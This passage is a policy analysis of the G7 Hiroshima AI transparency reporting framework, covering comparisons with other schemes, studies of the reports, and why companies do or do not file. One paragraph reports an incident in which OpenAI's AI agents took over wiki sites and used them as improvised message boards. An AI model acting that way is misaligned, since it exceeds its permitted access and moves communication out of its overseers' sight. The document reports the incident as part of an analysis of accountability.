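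The European Union has since required large companies to publish a version of these reports, with less success so far. *Comply Refuse or Defer* (2026), a study of the early results, found that 63 of 164 reports were incomplete. Most often, the incomplete reports covered only Romania, which had applied the rules early. Apple and Nestlé, for example, reported only on their Romanian subsidiaries. Some parent companies did not cooperate, and some companies used a clause that lets them withhold commercially sensitive information. There is also no central website, so readers have to search company pages and national registers in several languages.

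A company may give sensitive figures to an official but refuse to show them to its competitors. If AI developers reported failed safety tests confidentially to a national regulator, the public would have to trust the regulator to read the reports and act on them. An international review would have to check that the regulator did so.

### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to encourage companies to respect a short list of principles, now ten, on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. More than 20,000 companies take part. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive and must then report on its progress every year, but UN staff do not verify the reports.

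The Compact is stricter about deadlines than about content. It publicly marks a company that misses its deadline as "non-communicating" and expels it if it still doesn't report. It has expelled thousands of companies this way, many of them small. The Compact also passes on allegations of serious abuse to the company concerned and can mark the company as non-communicating if it refuses to discuss them, but it does not decide whether the allegations are true. A company with a poor record can therefore stay in for years as long as it keeps reporting and is willing to discuss any allegations.

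For most of its history the Compact let companies choose the format of their reports. In 2023 it made a standard online questionnaire compulsory, partly so that readers could compare the answers. The OECD made a similar change much earlier in the life of its Hiroshima framework, when it added checkboxes to the questionnaire.

Critics call the Compact an opportunity for "bluewashing", in which a company improves its image by associating itself with the UN's blue flag. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested this on about 3,000 American firms between 2000 and 2010. In both human rights and the environment, they separated fundamental improvements, which cost a company money, from more superficial ones. Members did better than non-members on the superficial measures but worse on the costly ones. Berliner and Prakash attribute this to the Compact's design. Members gain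 goodwill by joining and can keep it without changing expensive practices, because nobody monitors or enforces the principles.

The result does not necessarily mean that joining made firms behave worse. Companies with a bad reputation have more to gain from being associated with the UN, so they may be more likely to join. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because researchers cannot observe all of a company's reasons for joining.

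Other studies are more favourable. Ortas, Álvarez and Garayar (2015) found that in Spain, France and Japan, where the Compact is popular, companies that joined had better environmental, social and governance ratings. But such ratings draw partly on what companies disclose, so a scheme that requires annual reports could raise a company's score without changing much else.

Li and Wu (2020), in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*, avoided this problem by counting harmful incidents that outside sources reported. After joining the Compact, privately owned firms had fewer incidents, but publicly listed firms did not. Li and Wu suggest that conflicts between shareholders and other groups lead listed firms to make gestures instead of real changes. The difference between private and listed firms may explain part of the disagreement,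 since the American firms in Berliner and Prakash's study were mostly listed. A voluntary scheme without checks may help companies that already want to improve, while giving others an easy way to look as if they do.

### What carries over to AI

The table sets out who supplies the information in each scheme, who checks it, and what can happen to a company that performs badly.

| Scheme | Who supplies the information | Who checks it | What can follow |
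|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Transparency Reporting Framework | Online platforms, to the OECD's public website | The launch announcement describes no check | No stated penalty |
| Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises | Complainants and the company, to a National Contact Point | The National Contact Point, if it accepts the case | Mediation, recommendations, sometimes a public finding |
| Country-by-country tax reports | Large multinational groups, to tax authorities | Tax authorities; other governments review the national system | Audits and tax bills |
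| UN Global Compact | Member companies, in public annual reports | Nobody verifies the content | Expulsion for not reporting |

The Global Compact is the best guide to what would happen if the OECD enforced its own deadlines, as its delisting rules allow. Companies would probably submit their Hiroshima reports more punctually, and the OECD's list would no longer include those that had lost interest. But the evidence from the Compact gives little reason to think that this alone would make AI developers more careful. For that, the OECD would have to review the reports' contents or let someone else do so.

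A complaint procedure would be the easiest addition. The OECD could publish an address for complaints about a report, forward them to the company, and print its reply next to the original text. This would require no inspectors or new treaty. The experience of the National Contact Points suggests that the procedure would also need a deadline and enough staff to follow up, since a finding that took four years would concern AI models the company had long since replaced.

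The tax system would be much harder to copy. Governments would have to pass laws requiring AI developers to report, and then agree on what they should report. Tax authorities can use profits and employee numbers because countries measure them in roughly the same way, but no comparable unit exists for how well a company manages the risks of AI. Online platforms still disagree about what to count, even though they can count the posts they remove.

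The Hiroshima framework has less reason than the older schemes to forgo close review of company reports. UN staff could not closely examine more than 20,000 companies, and a tax authority has to choose which groups to audit. Only a few dozen companies develop the most advanced AI systems, so a small team at the OECD could read every report they file, compare it with the previous year's, and write back with questions.

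In another respect, the comparison is too reassuring. A tax authority can collect unpaid tax years later, with interest, and Uber can raise its drivers' pay after a critical finding. But the Code of Conduct also covers risks such as AI helping someone make biological weapons, where the damage could be irreversible by the time anyone complained or opened an audit.

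## What the published reports tell a reader

A small team could read the existing reports quickly. Based on the page counts that Bogen and colleagues list, the 24 reports filed by late November 2025 total 500 pages, and half are 17 pages or shorter. It is less clear what anyone could do with the information in them.

### Judging disclosure by its use

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the American policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied rules that make organisations publish specific facts for a defined purpose, such as safer food or less pollution. They call this targeted transparency. In their account, it works only if the people who receive the information change their decisions because of it, and the organisation that disclosed it notices those changes and improves its conduct in response.

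Since 1998, for example, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Diners see the grade at the door as they are deciding where to eat, and they need no training to understand it. An owner with a C may lose customers and can win them back by cleaning the kitchen. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 did badly by the same test, because people who learned that the level had risen from yellow to orange did not know what to do.

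Fung, Graham and Weil wrote about compulsory disclosure of standardised facts, whereas the Hiroshima framework is voluntary and relies heavily on free text. Companies also report on themselves under the framework, while restaurants do not set their own grades. The test is still fair, because the OECD wants the reports to make companies' safeguards comparable, the G7 wants them to foster accountability, and both aims depend on somebody using the reports.

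Disclosure can change what companies do. *Unmitigated?* cites a study of British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers after the government made them publish the figures in their annual reports. That rule was compulsory, and emissions have a common unit, so an investor can compare two companies' tonnages much more easily than their descriptions of how they manage risk.

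Readers also need different things from an AI report. A hospital choosing between two suppliers needs the same facts about both. A safety researcher needs statements specific enough to check, and a rival developer needs enough detail to copy a practice.

### What companies wrote in 2025

The OECD was the first to analyse the reports. In *How are AI developers managing risks?* (25 September 2025), Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito reviewed 20 submissions by theme. A companion OECD article, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, picks out ten findings.

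Organisations that build highly capable models reported capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks for society as a whole, while others concentrated on particular applications. Most organisations said that they tell users when AI is involved, but only some of the larger ones were trying out watermarks or cryptographic signatures. A government that wants reliable labels on AI-generated images can learn from this that these techniques were not yet in general use among the reporting companies.

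The OECD also found that companies with consumer products publish documents about their models, while companies that sell to other businesses mostly disclose information through contracts. So a business customer may already get better information privately than from a public report.

The article gives its findings in words such as "many", "most" and "a small number", but "most" of 20 organisations could mean 11 or 19. It also summarises companies' unchecked statements about themselves, so its findings are no more reliable than those statements. The OECD (2025) nevertheless announced in its press release that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", although the reports show only that the developers said they were doing this.

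Bogen and colleagues, most of them at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, published a more critical study in January 2026. They read 24 submissions, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed people who had designed the framework, worked for AI companies or represented civil society. Unlike the OECD, they also consulted people who had never filed a report. The survey had 8 to 20 mostly open-ended questions, depending on how well the respondent knew the framework. The respondents were a convenience sample, with researchers as the largest group, so the results cannot show how common an opinion is in the AI industry. The analysis of the submissions is the stronger part of the study because anyone can repeat it.

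Bogen and colleagues found that answers differed greatly by type of company. Enterprise technology companies wrote detailed, technical reports about safety teams and automated testing. Telecommunications operators and IT service firms described ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews they had extended to AI, but wrote little about the dangers of the most advanced models. Some small firms cited many standards to show that they were more mature than their size suggested, and others mixed advertising into their answers. Consultancies described the advice they give to clients.

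The developers of large general-purpose models were often vague about how their published policies work in practice, and the reports from some of the companies with the most important models were the least informative. Bogen and colleagues call this a paradox, since these companies have the most staff to write a report and face the closest public scrutiny. They suggest that such companies prefer to manage what the public sees through documents they design themselves. A more charitable explanation is that the companies had already answered many of the questions elsewhere and saw no reason to do so again.

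### Comparing two companies

Suppose the hospital wants to compare Anthropic with Microsoft. Anthropic's 2025 report has 10 pages, Microsoft's has 60, Google's has 28 and OpenAI's has 30. Length is a poor guide to content. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian company that marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

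The reports also differ in focus. Bogen and colleagues classified 13 as describing company-wide practice, 10 as mixing company policy with documentation for particular models, and one as mainly about models. Eight organisations wrote as AI developers, six wrote as deployers, and the rest combined the two roles or took another approach. A reader cannot tell which of two companies tests more when one describes its general testing policy and the other describes the tests for a single model.

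About a third of the organisations answered some questions by referring to earlier answers, and a third linked extensively to other websites. Some of these links led to further detail, but others were given instead of an answer. A reader comparing 24 companies on one question may therefore have to look in a different place for each company.

The website gives readers only limited help in finding relevant reports. According to the OECD, visitors can browse by keyword, country and reporting period. Bogen and colleagues recommended adding filters for organisation type, organisation size and individual topics, so that a small software company could find similar companies. Version 2.0 requires companies to state their role and lets them state their size, so the OECD now collects some of the information these filters would need.

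### Deciding what to believe

Once the hospital finds a relevant statement, it must decide whether the statement is true and whether it matters. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers, even the relatively detailed ones, were high-level and hard to verify.

The questions were part of the problem, because many of them in effect asked only whether an organisation does something. On privacy, companies tended to reply that they had policies, but they wrote little about how they obscure personal details in training data or stop a model from revealing what a user typed into it.

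Most organisations also failed to distinguish practices already in place from those they were planning or trying out. This is a serious weakness for a customer, because each case would justify a different decision. A company that writes "our approach includes independent testing before release" may have tested every model, tested one, or only recently decided to start.

Companies also rarely gave error rates or benchmark results for red teaming and safety evaluations. For example, one company might write that it "conducts rigorous adversarial testing", while another might write that two outside firms tested its latest model for six weeks and found 14 serious faults, 12 of which it fixed before release. The second statement could still be false, but researchers could check its details and customers could ask about the other two faults.

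Outsiders can sometimes check a statement in a report with a third party. For instance, a testing firm could confirm that it tested a model if the company names the firm and their contract allows the firm to answer. Outsiders cannot easily find out who approved a release, or whether that person felt free to refuse.

### One company's answers on incidents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed one such report, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), on 15 April 2025. Of its 39 answers, 33 consist of little or nothing but directions to other Anthropic pages, mostly on a website called the Transparency Hub. One other consists only of the word "yes". The remaining five contain more direct information, for example that all staff learn about the company's safety policy when they join.

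Incidents are useful to follow because they show whether a company's safeguards work in actual use. The questions had changed by the time Anthropic filed again in 2026. The table compares its 2025 answers with the OECD's current questions.

| Subject | Anthropic's answer in 2025 | What the OECD asks in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Using incident reports to identify risks | "yes" | How such reports lead to new risk assessments and corrective action |
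| Receiving reports from outsiders | A reference to the Transparency Hub | Whether the company receives reports, which groups can send them, and how |
| Recording the response to an incident | A reference to the Transparency Hub | Whether the company keeps records and how it uses them |
| Sharing information about incidents | References to the Hub, and a mention of an information-sharing agreement | Which channels the company uses and what type of information it shares |
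| Incidents that have occurred | No question | No question |

The agreement in the fourth row is among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic helped to found. Anthropic writes that the agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The OECD also asked whether the company reports incident-related information publicly, which is different from sharing it with competitors. Anthropic did not answer yes or no on the form.

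A patient reader can learn much more from the pages the report refers to than from the report itself. In one copy of the Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes tests for deception, for attempts to get round a model's safeguards and for unexpected abilities, as well as work with outside experts and independent organisations. It is also sensible for a company to maintain one set of documents instead of rewriting them for every reporting scheme.

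Anthropic filed its report in April 2025, and most of the answers refer to *Voluntary Commitments*, a part of the Hub that has since changed. By June 2026, it described a framework for complying with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that California enacted in September 2025. The newer text may be more useful to a customer, but a researcher who wants to know what Anthropic did in April 2025 would need an archived copy. Bogen and colleagues warned of this problem and advised companies to put the information in the report itself, even if they have to copy and paste it.

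Version 2.0 of the form should make evasive answers harder. A company has to select whether it both receives and shares reports of risks and incidents, does only one, or does neither. The OECD also asks for web addresses or instructions for submitting a report, which readers can try out. A company can still fill the text boxes with links, but it has to answer the multiple-choice question directly.

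Neither version includes a question about which incidents happened. A company could describe a thorough procedure for recording and investigating incidents without disclosing any, so the hospital could not tell from the report whether the company had a poor record.

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its AI agents had taken over wiki sites and used them as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company said that such incidents called for more transparency. Its second Hiroshima report appeared on the OECD's website on 2 October, but the questionnaire did not require OpenAI to mention the episode. The public learned of it from a news agency's reporting and the company's own statement.

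If the reports listed incidents, companies that look hard for problems would have longer lists, and readers could wrongly conclude that those companies are more dangerous. Some details could also help attackers. The OECD could reduce both problems by asking each company for a short account of its most serious incident of the year, what it changed afterwards, and how it knows the change worked.

### What version 2.0 improved

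The OECD addressed several of the weaknesses that Bogen and colleagues had found. They had recommended asking who has authority to make decisions in high-risk situations and whether the board oversees AI risk. In version 2.0, the OECD asks who can approve deploying a system and who is ultimately accountable for risk decisions, and it includes a box for board oversight. It did not adopt their suggestion to ask whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure.

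In a few places, the OECD now asks companies to separate plans from practice. It invites them to say whether their measures for telling users that they are dealing with AI are planned, in testing or limited to certain products. The question on controls for AI agents has a box for "Not currently implemented", but most other lists have no such option. A ticked box presumably means that the practice exists, but it could cover one product or many.

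Many questions also have a field for the tools and metrics a company uses. A company can name a benchmark there without giving its model's score, so readers have to look for the result in the company's own documentation.

Boxes left empty are harder to interpret, because a company may not follow the practice, may follow it under another name, or may have skipped the box. On secure testing, the OECD lets organisations answer in as much detail as they think appropriate, or describe their approach in general terms under "other". If 12 of 30 companies tick "network isolation", at least 12 report using it, and the number that use it could be considerably higher.

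The first figures from the new form concern AI agents. The OECD analysed 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026, and said in a post on 1 December that 26 of the organisations build or deploy agents. Some have a handful for internal research, while others have added them across thousands of product releases. Uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

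Of the 26 organisations, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Sixteen described how they account for agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to. These assessments matter because a language model that may be harmless when it only writes text could do real damage with access to a company's email and payment systems. One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees, which checks for each AI tool "what it could do without human action".

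The 77 percent and 31 percent figures probably can't be compared as shares of companies that follow each practice, because the questionnaire asked about only one of them. It has a box for specific practices to identify agents' risks, so every company saw that option. It has no box for assessing the whole system, so the eight companies counted are those that described such an assessment unprompted. Eight is therefore a minimum, since some of the other 18 may carry out the same assessments and not have mentioned them.

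Six organisations build or deploy agents but did not report a specific practice for finding their risks, although the form included a prompt for it. Some may use agents only for minor tasks, or may consider their general procedures sufficient. Still, a company that wants to look responsible has an incentive to tick any box that applies, so an unticked box is stronger evidence than usual that the practice is missing.

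These counts give Microsoft and a very small consultancy the same weight. They also cover only organisations that volunteered, so they cannot show what share of all companies with agents take precautions. Version 1 did not cover agents, so the figures cannot be compared with 2025. They are still more precise than "many" and "most". A company can see from them that its peers treat agents as a separate source of risk, and can read how in the free-text answers.

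### Describing a process without naming a risk

Version 2.0 does not require companies to name the risks they face, the gap that *Unmitigated?* identified, but it gives them some opportunities to do so. A company can tick a box to say that it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the same box covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, so a reader cannot tell which of these worries the company. Companies must answer the next question, on when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", and the OECD says that they "may" include examples of contexts in which their systems could pose such a risk.

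The rest of *Unmitigated?* gives an idea of what companies do when they have a choice. Alexander Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, examined 200 of the world's largest listed companies, made up of the top 100 by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company and any Hiroshima reports they could find. A language model searched the documents for mentions of 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked each classification.

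Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the same is true of 62 percent of the largest 1,000, plus or minus about eight points. Five risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up more than half of all acknowledgements.

The researchers then compared these results with a survey of 272 experts on AI risk. The experts had rated dangerous capabilities and careless competition between developers among the most severe risks, but almost no company acknowledged either. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination and only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users do not want. These two percentages are based on only 15 developers. The sample also excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publish a good deal about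 misalignment, because they were not listed on a stock exchange.

An acknowledgement doesn't show that a company has done anything about a risk, and a company may be managing risks it hasn't mentioned in public. The researchers asked 173 companies for corrections, but only 16 replied. Even so, the pattern suggests that companies left to choose will name familiar risks, especially those that could cost them money, and leave out severe ones that would mainly harm other people. An optional question is unlikely to change which risks they report.

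*Unmitigated?* proposes that all large companies report on a short common list of risks. Each company would add the risks its industry is especially vulnerable to and those it is responsible for because of its role in AI. For instance, a bank that uses AI agents would report on AI-assisted cyberattacks because it is large, on fraud because it is a bank, and on how multiple agents interact because it deploys them. For each risk, the company would state which of its safeguards applies.

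A company can acknowledge that theft of its model is a risk without describing its defences. Companies usually justify their silence by saying that disclosure would show attackers where they are weak, but *Unmitigated?* points out that American listed companies already have to describe publicly how they manage cybersecurity risks.

A compulsory list could also become a formality. Companies might copy the same paragraph about each risk from year to year, as many do in the risk sections of their annual reports. Linking safeguards to risks would help more than the list alone. Readers could then see if a company named biological weapons as a risk but listed no safeguard against them, or listed only a data privacy policy. Under the current form, that company could submit a report full of sound general procedures without revealing this gap.

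### Who acts on the reports

Little is known about whether customers have used the reports to choose a supplier. Bogen and colleagues asked respondents who knew the framework which information in other organisations' reports helped them decide whom to work with, and what was missing. The published findings mostly describe how customers could use the reports, rather than how they have used them. The findings list information that buyers could act on, including test results, a system's limits, evidence of outside audits, and the origin and treatment of data. The 2025 reports lacked much of this information.

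Lack of awareness is a further obstacle, since better answers will not help the hospital's purchasing office if it has never heard of the website. About half of the respondents to the survey by Bogen and colleagues had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail, and people who answer a survey on AI governance are probably better informed than the average software buyer. Companies that deploy other firms' models often did not realise that the reports could inform their business decisions.

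Companies do not seem sure who their readers are. University of Tokyo researchers found that the organisations they interviewed had five different audiences in mind, including international bodies and policymakers. A report for the OECD needs different content from a report for a customer. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies name their main audience and add a technical annex for expert readers. They also recommend telling developers whether and how policymakers use the answers, which suggests that developers do not know.

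Other AI companies may get the most from the reports. They understand the vocabulary, and a general description can be enough to give them an idea. They also need less proof that a company does what it reports, because a developer can judge whether a rival's release procedure makes sense and adopt it even if the rival does not always follow it.

There is more evidence that organisations respond to the work of writing a report. The OECD found that several participants benefited unexpectedly because the exercise got technical, legal and executive staff to talk to each other. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also lists internal benefits that participants reported.

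Fung, Graham and Weil had a different mechanism in mind, in which a company improves because readers react to what it discloses. A company that gains only from writing the report could get the same benefit from a confidential questionnaire. The testimony also comes from organisations that chose to take part and spoke to researchers or officials about it. Better communication between departments does not necessarily make a model safer. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state how their practices have changed because of the framework, which would at least give outsiders a specific claim to examine.

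Readers can also look for changes by comparing an organisation's successive reports. By the end of November 2026, 16 organisations had reported under both versions. But the OECD rewrote the questions in between, so a new answer may reflect only a new question. Where the 2025 answer was a link to a page that has since changed, the report no longer provides the original answer for comparison. If the form stayed unchanged and organisations wrote out their answers instead of linking to them, their 2027 reports would be easier to compare with those from 2026.

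## Which companies report, which do not, and why

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 under version 2.0. Fifteen organisations appear in both groups, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and six large Japanese companies. Google is the sixteenth if an unnamed American entry belongs to it.

Nine organisations from the first round had not filed a second report, among them Amazon, SoftBank, the Israeli model developer AI21 and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. Some absences may mean little. Amazon, the Japanese AI firm ABEJA and the Danish company Milestone had filed in autumn 2025, so their second reports were less than seven weeks overdue. TELUS Digital did not file again, but its parent company, TELUS, did.

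Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, whereas no French organisation reported in 2025. France took over the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, supplied nine of the first 25 reports and eight of the next 35. The OECD lists no report in either year from Italy or the United Kingdom, although both belong to the G7. Recruitment by national governments therefore seems to matter a good deal, though the new form's appeal to small firms may explain part of the French increase.

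The number of reports is a poor guide to how many developers of advanced AI take part. The newcomers include Cohere, a Canadian company that trains its own language models, the Paris transport operator RATP, and a marketplace for freelancers. A private school in South Korea has reported twice. Meta and xAI, which both develop large general-purpose models, have never reported, and neither has any Chinese company. Mistral, the best-known French developer, has promised a report but had not filed one by the end of November.

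### Promises and reports

When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, it published the names of organisations that had pledged to use it. There are 56, again counting one blank entry as Google. Six months later, 21 had filed. The 35 that had not included Mistral, Amazon, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando.

Organisations that had reported before were much more likely to follow through on their pledge. Of the 16 pledging organisations that had filed in 2025, 11 filed again, compared with 10 of the 40 newcomers. A returning organisation already has a coordinator and an earlier report to work from, while a newcomer may not realise how many departments it must consult until after it has pledged.

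The first launch went better, since Amazon was the only one of the 13 pledged companies to miss the first round. But those were large companies, and at least half had helped design the questionnaire. The 2026 figures are provisional because the OECD will accept reports for its next analysis until 15 January 2027. Organisations can also report without pledging. Under version 2.0, 14 organisations that were not on the May list did so, including Anthropic and NTT.

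About half of the organisations that helped design the framework have not reported under it. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that contributed to the design. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of these had submitted reports by late 2025. OpenText has since submitted one, which brings the total to nine if Google's report also covers Google DeepMind, which the paper lists separately.

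The eight that have never filed include SaferAI, which assesses other companies' risk management, LNE, a French testing laboratory, and DFKI, a German research centre. Much of the questionnaire may not apply to these three. Meta, Mistral and the American data company Databricks do not have that excuse, and they knew the questions in advance and have the staff to answer them.

### Who may file

Some organisations cannot report because the OECD accepts reports only from those whose home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI. Infosys can file because India, though not an OECD member, belongs to the Global Partnership.

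These conditions exclude companies from some of the countries that support the process. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 such countries among the 57 in the Friends Group: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They were less certain about Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, because the European Union itself adheres to the Recommendation, which might qualify its members. Indonesia and Thailand are negotiating to join the OECD, which would make their companies eligible.

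The exclusion of the Emirates probably weakens the framework the most, because the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon family of language models. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the framework to every country in the Friends Group. In June 2026 the OECD still required an eligible location, although a country on the list of 13 may have qualified since January by joining one of the three groups.

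Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba probably cannot file from China, which is not an OECD member and appears to meet neither of the other conditions. A Chinese company might try to file through a subsidiary in an eligible country, since the rules do not define where a multinational group is "based". China's absence could reflect a lack of interest, but the eligibility rules could also explain it. In 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that governments announced at a summit in Seoul.

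The location rule does not explain why Meta and xAI are missing, because both are American. They also signed the Seoul commitments, so they do not reject voluntary promises on principle.

### What customers might infer from silence

A customer might infer that a company that stays silent about its safety practices has something to hide, since a company with good practices would want to show them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set out the conditions under which this inference is correct. Economists call the result unravelling because the companies with the best practices disclose first, then the next best, and so on.

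Suppose the safety practices of five AI companies deserve scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each company knows its own score. Customers know the five scores but not which company has which, so they assume every company that doesn't report has the average score of that group. Customers can check any report, and filing is free. At each step, the table shows the highest-scoring company that has not yet reported.

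| Scores of the silent companies | Value customers put on each | Best silent company | What it gains by filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 10, 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The best company files first because customers would otherwise assume it is average. Customers then think less of the companies that haven't filed, which gives the next best company a reason to file. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from filing. Customers can infer how good that company is from the fact that it hasn't filed, so disclosure doesn't have to be compulsory.

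Now suppose that filing costs 25 points. The companies with 90 and 70 still file, because they gain 40 and 30. The company with 50 would gain only 20, so it stays silent along with the two below it. Customers value all three at 30, which undervalues the best of them and overvalues the worst. A customer can no longer conclude that a silent company is bad, only that it is probably not among the best.

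When filing is costly, a company's decision also depends on what customers expect. If customers already expected the company with 50 to report, they would value a silent company at 20, the average of 10 and 30. The company with 50 would then do better by filing, because it would have 25 left after the cost of 25, compared with 20 if it stayed silent. So the same companies facing the same cost could settle into filing either two reports or three. This gives governments a reason to promote the framework, because a company loses more by not filing when more customers expect a report.

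The argument fails if customers cannot check the reports, because the company with 10 can copy the report of the company with 90. If filing is free, all five may submit equally impressive reports, and customers will still value each at 50. If filing costs anything, no company will pay for a report that leaves its customers' opinion unchanged unless it gains some other benefit.

### Which case fits the framework

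Customers are largely unable to check the Hiroshima reports. Bogen and colleagues found most answers difficult to verify, and *Unmitigated?* pointed out that a company can describe its risk management without naming a risk. If the worst company copied the best company's report and the claims were false, employees or journalists might expose it, but it could copy a vague report without lying.

Companies could make their reports easier to check by including details such as the names of the outside firms that tested their models. By Grossman and Milgrom's logic, the safest company should do this first. Few companies did so in 2025, which suggests that they either saw little reward in it or had other reasons to withhold details, such as contracts with testers and fear of helping attackers.

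Preparing a report can take little work. At a public event in November 2025, recorded in the University of Tokyo's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026), Koichi Takagi of the telecommunications company KDDI described how he prepared its first report. He replaced "your organization" in each question with the company's name and had tools such as ChatGPT draft the answers, largely from information KDDI had already published. Colleagues then reviewed and corrected the drafts.

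This method also shows that a fluent report is weak evidence of what a company does. A language model can write a plausible answer about risk management for almost any company, and readers cannot tell how carefully anyone checked that answer against the company's actual practices.

Other companies found the work harder. Ema and colleagues report that some had to collect new information and write extra documents, and that several Japanese companies struggled to explain the exercise to their departments. Momoko Hosono of Fujitsu had to bring together the company's research, ethics, quality and security teams, as well as offices abroad. Japanese companies also have to write in English. The University of Tokyo (2026) has published a handbook for them, with a worksheet that staff can pass between departments.

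Reporting takes a larger share of a small firm's resources. Of the first 24 reports, 18 came from organisations with at least 250 employees. Bogen and colleagues heard that some smaller companies lack the time and policy knowledge to file, and that firms building on other companies' models may not have the information to answer the questions. Some specialised firms assumed that the scheme was only for developers of large models. Several very small consultancies have nevertheless reported under version 2.0.

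Preparing a report would cost a company as large as Meta very little, but publishing one may be risky because lawyers could quote it in court and competitors could learn from it. But companies control what they write, and Anthropic met the requirements in 2025 mostly by linking to pages that were already public.

Customers who have never heard of the framework will draw no conclusion from a missing report. Meta's absence is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its safety work, and better evidence that it expects little benefit from filing or little harm from not filing.

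### What companies hope to gain

If customers rarely read the reports, companies must have other reasons to write them. In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, seven of them Japanese and four American. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report, and they spoke for themselves, not officially for their employers. Anthropic had not replied by then, but in July the University of Tokyo's *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025) listed it among 12 interviewed organisations.

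The motives depended on whom a company wanted to reach:

- **International bodies:** Some companies wanted the G7 and the OECD to see them as leaders in responsible AI. They also hoped that national laws would accept similar reports, which would save them work.
- **Governments and regulators:** Companies wanted to show that they were ready for future oversight, and to influence the rules.
- **Business customers and technical partners:** A detailed report can help a buyer assess a supplier and can clarify who is responsible for which risks.
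- **The public:** This group includes shareholders and students looking for jobs, as well as consumers. Companies hoped to gain their trust and strengthen the brand.
- **Their own staff:** Writing the report made departments agree on what the company does and who is in charge of it.

Only the business customers resemble the buyers in Grossman and Milgrom's theory. A company that writes its report for a ministry may care more about having a say in policy discussions than about proving that its tests are better than a competitor's.

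Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC said at the November event that NEC had joined partly because it expected Japanese policy to follow the Hiroshima discussions and wanted industry to have a say while officials were still designing the rules. Muneki Nemoto of NTT said that institutional investors had made more enquiries, and global companies had asked for advice more often, since NTT began speaking publicly about its work. He did not separate the effect of the report from that of the speeches.

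Others emphasised what they had learned. Rakuten found that it could adapt many of its existing IT controls to AI. Naohiro Furukawa, who had been solely responsible for AI governance at ABEJA since 2020, said that difficult questions led him to notice things he had overlooked. He also said that the company took part because Arisa Ema had invited it.

These accounts come from companies that chose to report, some of which were speaking at an event to promote reporting, so they cannot show why other companies did not report. Praise for the framework also did not always lead to a second report. SoftBank and ABEJA both praised it in November 2025 and pledged to use version 2.0, but neither had filed again a year later.

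Business organisations like the scheme chiefly because it is voluntary and common to many countries. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) calls it a "promising potential tool" and stresses that companies share information at their own discretion. Paula Goldman of Salesforce endorses it more strongly in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a July 2026 article on the OECD's blog. Goldman argues that the main obstacle to responsible AI is regulatory as well as technical, because countries are writing different rules with different definitions of risk, and that a shared format would help companies cope.

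For transparency to be a competitive advantage, however, customers have to be able to tell a better report from a worse one.

### The dispute over ranking

On 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues held a meeting in Tokyo for companies, officials and academics. They presented criteria for evaluating the reports along with a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. The meeting's rules forbid revealing who said what.

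Ema and colleagues largely side with the objectors. They argue that simple scores would discourage companies from taking part and would ignore differences between industries and cultures. They also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. A company could raise its score by adding the phrases that graders look for, without improving its safety tests. Ema and colleagues would treat a report as a "credit for transparency efforts" and leave audits to separate schemes.

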